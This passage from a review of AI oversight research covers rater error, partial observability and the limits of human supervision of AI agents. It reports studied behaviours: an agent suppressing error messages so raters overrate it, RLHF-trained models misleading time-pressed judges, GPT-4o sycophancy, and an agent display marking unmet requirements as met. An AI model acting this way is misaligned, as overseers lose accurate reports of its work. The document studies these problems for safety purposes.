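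The result is a forecast, not an upper limit, so a developer who needs a limit would have to add a safety margin in case the forecast is too low. The method also needs an automatic way to recognise harm, and either many answers per query or direct access to the model's probabilities. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. People therefore label very little, but they have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

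The largest deployments in the study were up to 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas real systems answer billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest recomputing the forecasts from live traffic, which would help when users' requests change gradually but would give no warning of an attacker using a new and much more effective kind of query.

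## When the human answer is wrong or misinformed

An audit counts a failure only if the person checking recognises it. Training has the same weakness, because a system learns from whatever verdict people give, right or wrong. The damage from wrong verdicts depends mostly on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic error

A person who clicks the wrong button by accident makes a *random error*, which the next person to label the same case probably won't repeat. Someone who believes that every contract has a blue cover makes a *systematic error*. They will mislabel every contract with a white cover, and so will colleagues who share the belief.

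More labels cure random errors. Suppose each person who sorts papers for the cleaning robot is right 80% of the time, whatever the paper, and their errors are independent. The majority verdict of five people is right 94% of the time, and that of eleven people is right 99% of the time. Nobody even has to label the same paper twice, because a model trained on many similar papers averages the errors out. If people choose the wrong one of two labels with probability $e$, the model needs roughly

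$\dfrac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$

times as many labels as it would without errors. That is about 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Suppose some contracts have the signature on the back, and each person has only a 30% chance of recognising one. A majority vote of five people is right only 16% of the time. With enough labels per contract, the majority is almost always wrong, and the model learns to throw these contracts away.

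The same thing happens with scores. If a rater's scores are off by $b$ on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ scores is

$b^2 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{n}$.

More labels shrink only the second term. The table uses made-up numbers to compare one careful label, which takes half an hour, with quick labels of the same case, which take six minutes each.

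| Labels | Average error (b) | Scatter (σ) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five quick labels, random error only | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Five quick labels that are one point too high on average | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 quick labels that are one point too high on average | 1 | 2 | 1.004 |

Five quick labels together are more accurate than one careful label if the errors in the quick labels are purely random. But if quick raters consistently overrate the case by one point, adding more of them will never make their combined label more accurate than the careful one.

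Disagreement among raters shows how much their labels vary, but it doesn't reveal the errors they share, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. To measure shared error, someone has to slowly review a random sample of the quickly labelled cases. Auditors can then use the same correction method for the quick human labels as they use for a model's labels.

### What a label teaches

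Christiano wanted to train systems on random samples of their live decisions partly because a system may not transfer what it learned from old cases to new ones. Random sampling removes the need for transfer only if people can judge the sampled cases. If some are too difficult, people can label only the ones they understand, and the system has to extrapolate to the rest.

At least two rules fit labels on cases that people judge correctly: "predict what is true" and "predict what the person would say". Adding more labels of that kind can't distinguish between the rules, but they can give opposite answers on difficult cases. A system that has learned the second rule will endorse a flawed proof if a person would have believed it.

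When every label is correct, a model that predicts the person's answers and a model that predicts the truth fit the labels equally well. Predictable mistakes give the first model an advantage. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labels are mistakes that follow a pattern. The model that predicts the person gets these labels right. The model that predicts the truth, if it gives each mistaken label a probability of 1%, adds about 230 nats to its total training loss. Training therefore favours the model that has learned the person's mistakes. More careful labelling removes the mistakes, but then the two models fit equally well again, so training still doesn't favour the one that predicts the truth.

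Developers can tell the rules apart using cases where they know the truth and an ordinary rater would get it wrong. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several sources of such cases. People can sometimes run a program or an experiment and observe the result, or pay a better expert. Both sources run out as tasks get harder, and waiting for the outcome is undesirable when an agent might hurt someone. Leike's alternative is to plant a flaw in an output. The altered version is almost certainly worse, so nobody has to know how good the original was. It is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

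### Raters who see only part of the work

A competent rater can still be wrong about work they didn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person reads its log. If the installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has told the computer to discard error messages. In that case the log is empty, just as it would be if the agent had never tried, and the person has to guess which happened.

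Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, not trying 0, a reported failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. The installation succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of three policies and how two raters would judge them. The trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, and the suspicious rater thinks the chance is 90%.

| Policy | True value | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
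|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and report errors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Try, and hide errors | −0.2 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

A reward model learns the values that raters assign, so if the raters are trusting, the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. People overestimate the agent's work more than they would overestimate the best policy's, so the agent gets a higher score.

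Too much suspicion leads to a different fault, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to correct the rater's underestimate of its work. In another example, a successful installation produces no message. A suspicious rater assumes that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that training leads to at least one of these faults whenever none of the truly best policies also looks best to the rater. The result holds even with unlimited labels, and it assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, but such a rater wouldn't need to check the agent.

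Developers could do better if they knew what raters believe. Let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability that a rater gives to the sequence of events $s$ after seeing $o$, and let $G(s)$ be the true value of that sequence. The rater then judges $o$ by the average

$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$.

Comparisons determine these averages up to a constant, but different values of $G$ can produce the same averages. Suppose a rater sees a message that the installation succeeded, and thinks it equally likely that the agent had or hadn't switched off error messages. If both kinds of success are worth 1, the average is 1. If success with error messages off is worth 11 and success with them on is worth −9, the average is also 1. A training procedure that settled on the second set of values would teach the agent to switch off error messages, even with a perfect model of the rater.

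The comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant exactly when every non-zero change to $G$ that could come from different rewards for individual states alters at least one of the rater's averages. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three versions, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because, under their theory, the labels weren't enough to determine it.

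No developer knows what a person believes about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of a few features. In an early experiment, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could credit their approval to grasping, which they meant to reward, rather than to holding the hand in front of the ball.

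The raters' beliefs don't have to be correct for this to work, but they have to vary enough. Suppose a rater scores the cleaning robot by adding the value of tidiness to the value of care with documents. If they believe every tidy robot was also careful, and give each one 5, tidiness and care could be worth 2 and 3, or 5 and 0. If they then give 2 to a robot they believe was tidy but careless, tidiness must be worth 2 and care 3. In general, the linear span of the rater's beliefs about everything they see must include all the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate these beliefs, but their work is entirely theoretical.

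It may be simpler to show people more of what happened. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring systems can find both important choices that an agent never showed its user and evidence of them that the user can check.

### Systems that learn to persuade

If raters approve some wrong answers, training can make a system better at producing such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with human judges. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Another wrote programs, and the judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often the judges approved wrong outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

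| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain the gap. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote.

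These rates also show that extra labels can help before a model is trained but make things worse afterwards. In the top row, a judge recognised a wrong answer 59% of the time before the model was trained and 35% afterwards. If five judges each had those chances independently, their majority would have been right about 67% of the time before training but only 24% afterwards.

It is less clear whether ordinary training produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage, so they couldn't identify the correct answers. The language model received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn to give convincing answers but had little chance of learning to give correct ones.

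Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and supplying the passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The original team told them that limited information was a deliberate part of the design. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

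The human results are therefore still good evidence that people under time pressure can be fooled, but weak evidence about how often normal training teaches a model to fool them. The missing passages also fit the theory of partial observation, since a reward model that can't check an answer can only reward it for sounding plausible.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has led to misleading behaviour in real products. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely *sycophantic*, telling users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

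### Attention when almost everything is harmless

People also make more mistakes when there is rarely anything to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in artificial baggage scans. The share of targets they missed quadrupled when the share of scans containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other laboratory studies that found miss rates of 40% or more when at most one trial in ten contained a target. It also gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

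Part of this may be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a shadow on a scan is ten times as likely to appear when a bag contains a weapon as when it doesn't. If half of all bags contain weapons, a bag with the shadow has a 91% chance of containing one. If only 1% do, the chance is 9%, and a person who wants to be right as often as possible should let the bag through, though that is the wrong aim when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People's attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses to mind wandering. Telling people to be more suspicious wouldn't help when they have stopped paying attention.

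Harmful actions by AI agents may be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. Anthropic's automatic screening blocked only one action in 47,000 in August 2026. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to them. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner reported paying less attention as permission requests became familiar, and another reported often approving them without much thought when in a hurry. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, presumably also paid little attention to what they approved.

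Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each person worked through six short Python tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who didn't. Four of every six tasks contained a defect of some kind, so the conditions favoured staying alert.

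A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Nearly all such evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI systems in real work.

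### Getting better verdicts from people

Developers can start by giving more weight to better raters. If raters make independent errors and two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $a$ is

$\log \dfrac{a}{1-a}$.

A rater with 60% accuracy gets a weight of 0.41, and one with 90% accuracy gets 2.20. Five 60% raters who agree have a combined weight of 2.03, so one 90% rater who disagrees should outvote them.

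When people compare outputs, a less consistent rater can provide more information than a consistent one. Suppose a rater prefers the better of two outputs with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where β is the rater's consistency and Δ is the true gap between the scores. Each answer then provides $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ units of Fisher information about the gap. For a gap of 0.1, a rater with β = 10 provides about 79 times as much information as one with β = 1. For a gap of 1, the rater with β = 1 provides about 43 times as much, because the more consistent rater almost always picks the better output, and would do the same if the gap were 2 or 5. Consistent raters are therefore most useful for close calls, but less consistent ones can be better for measuring how much worse a bad output is.

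To use either formula, developers have to know how reliable each rater is. Agreement with other raters is a poor measure, because it favours people who share the majority's mistakes. Accuracy on cases with known answers is a better one.

Another option is to review fewer cases and spend longer on each. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that longer reviews find more defects. People also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, which may mean that they were reading and thinking. Doubling the time per case halves the number of cases reviewed, so it finds more failures only if people recognise more than twice the share of the failures they see. If the verdicts also train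 the system, slower reviews that miss fewer failures have another advantage, because every missed failure is labelled as good behaviour in the training data.

People can review an agent's work faster and still become more confident in its wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve people used it to check an agent's answers. They worked slightly faster than with the ordinary display, and their accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, since some marked requirements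 that the agent hadn't met.

Planted test cases could keep people alert by making targets less rare, but the evidence from visual search is discouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each scan. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

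Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring how much people miss. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted failures and find 12 real ones in an audit, the sample probably contained about 20. This estimate holds only if the planted failures are as hard to recognise as the real ones. If they are easier, it will be too low.

People may also judge better with help from AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using scientific and technical claims that most people know little about. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.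 With debate and weighted voting among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The starting figures are low because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic.

Even in the best of these results, a third of the verdicts were wrong. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily have produced an increase of that size.

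Leike's results from OpenAI were similarly mixed. A model trained to criticise code became better at finding planted bugs, but people who used its criticism weren't measurably better at recognising faulty programs. In another experiment, a model had to solve school maths problems in a way that convinced a small checking model, while a rival model tried to convince the checker that wrong solutions were right. People with 45 seconds per problem became better at judging the first model's solutions as its training went on. When a model was instead trained in the ordinary way for correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the model that learned to write checkable solutions gained less ability than training could have given it.

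### Learning from weak labels

Even if people can't give better labels, a capable system might still learn to do better than the labels it gets. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then compared the larger model's score with the small model's score and with the score the larger model gets when trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60% and the larger model would score 80% with correct labels, a score of 70% means the larger model has recovered half the gap.

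This can work when the small model's errors are close to random, because the larger model averages them out and can use the groupings it learned in pretraining. But the larger model can copy systematic errors, much as Wang and colleagues' models learned from their own mistakes when trained on their own majority answers.

According to Leike, the larger models clearly beat their supervisors on a range of standard language tasks but improved very little on reward modelling, even with thousands of times as much pretraining compute. He took this as some evidence that training on ordinary human ratings won't keep working once systems are much more capable than their raters. He also cautioned that people differ from small models, and thought in 2024 that people could still usually tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

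Later researchers have tried to improve the weak supervisor's labels instead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher than when it saw only the proposer's output. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. The researchers didn't train a model on these verdicts. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate, though this could be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with weaker models therefore can't assume that methods that help people judge will also help those models.
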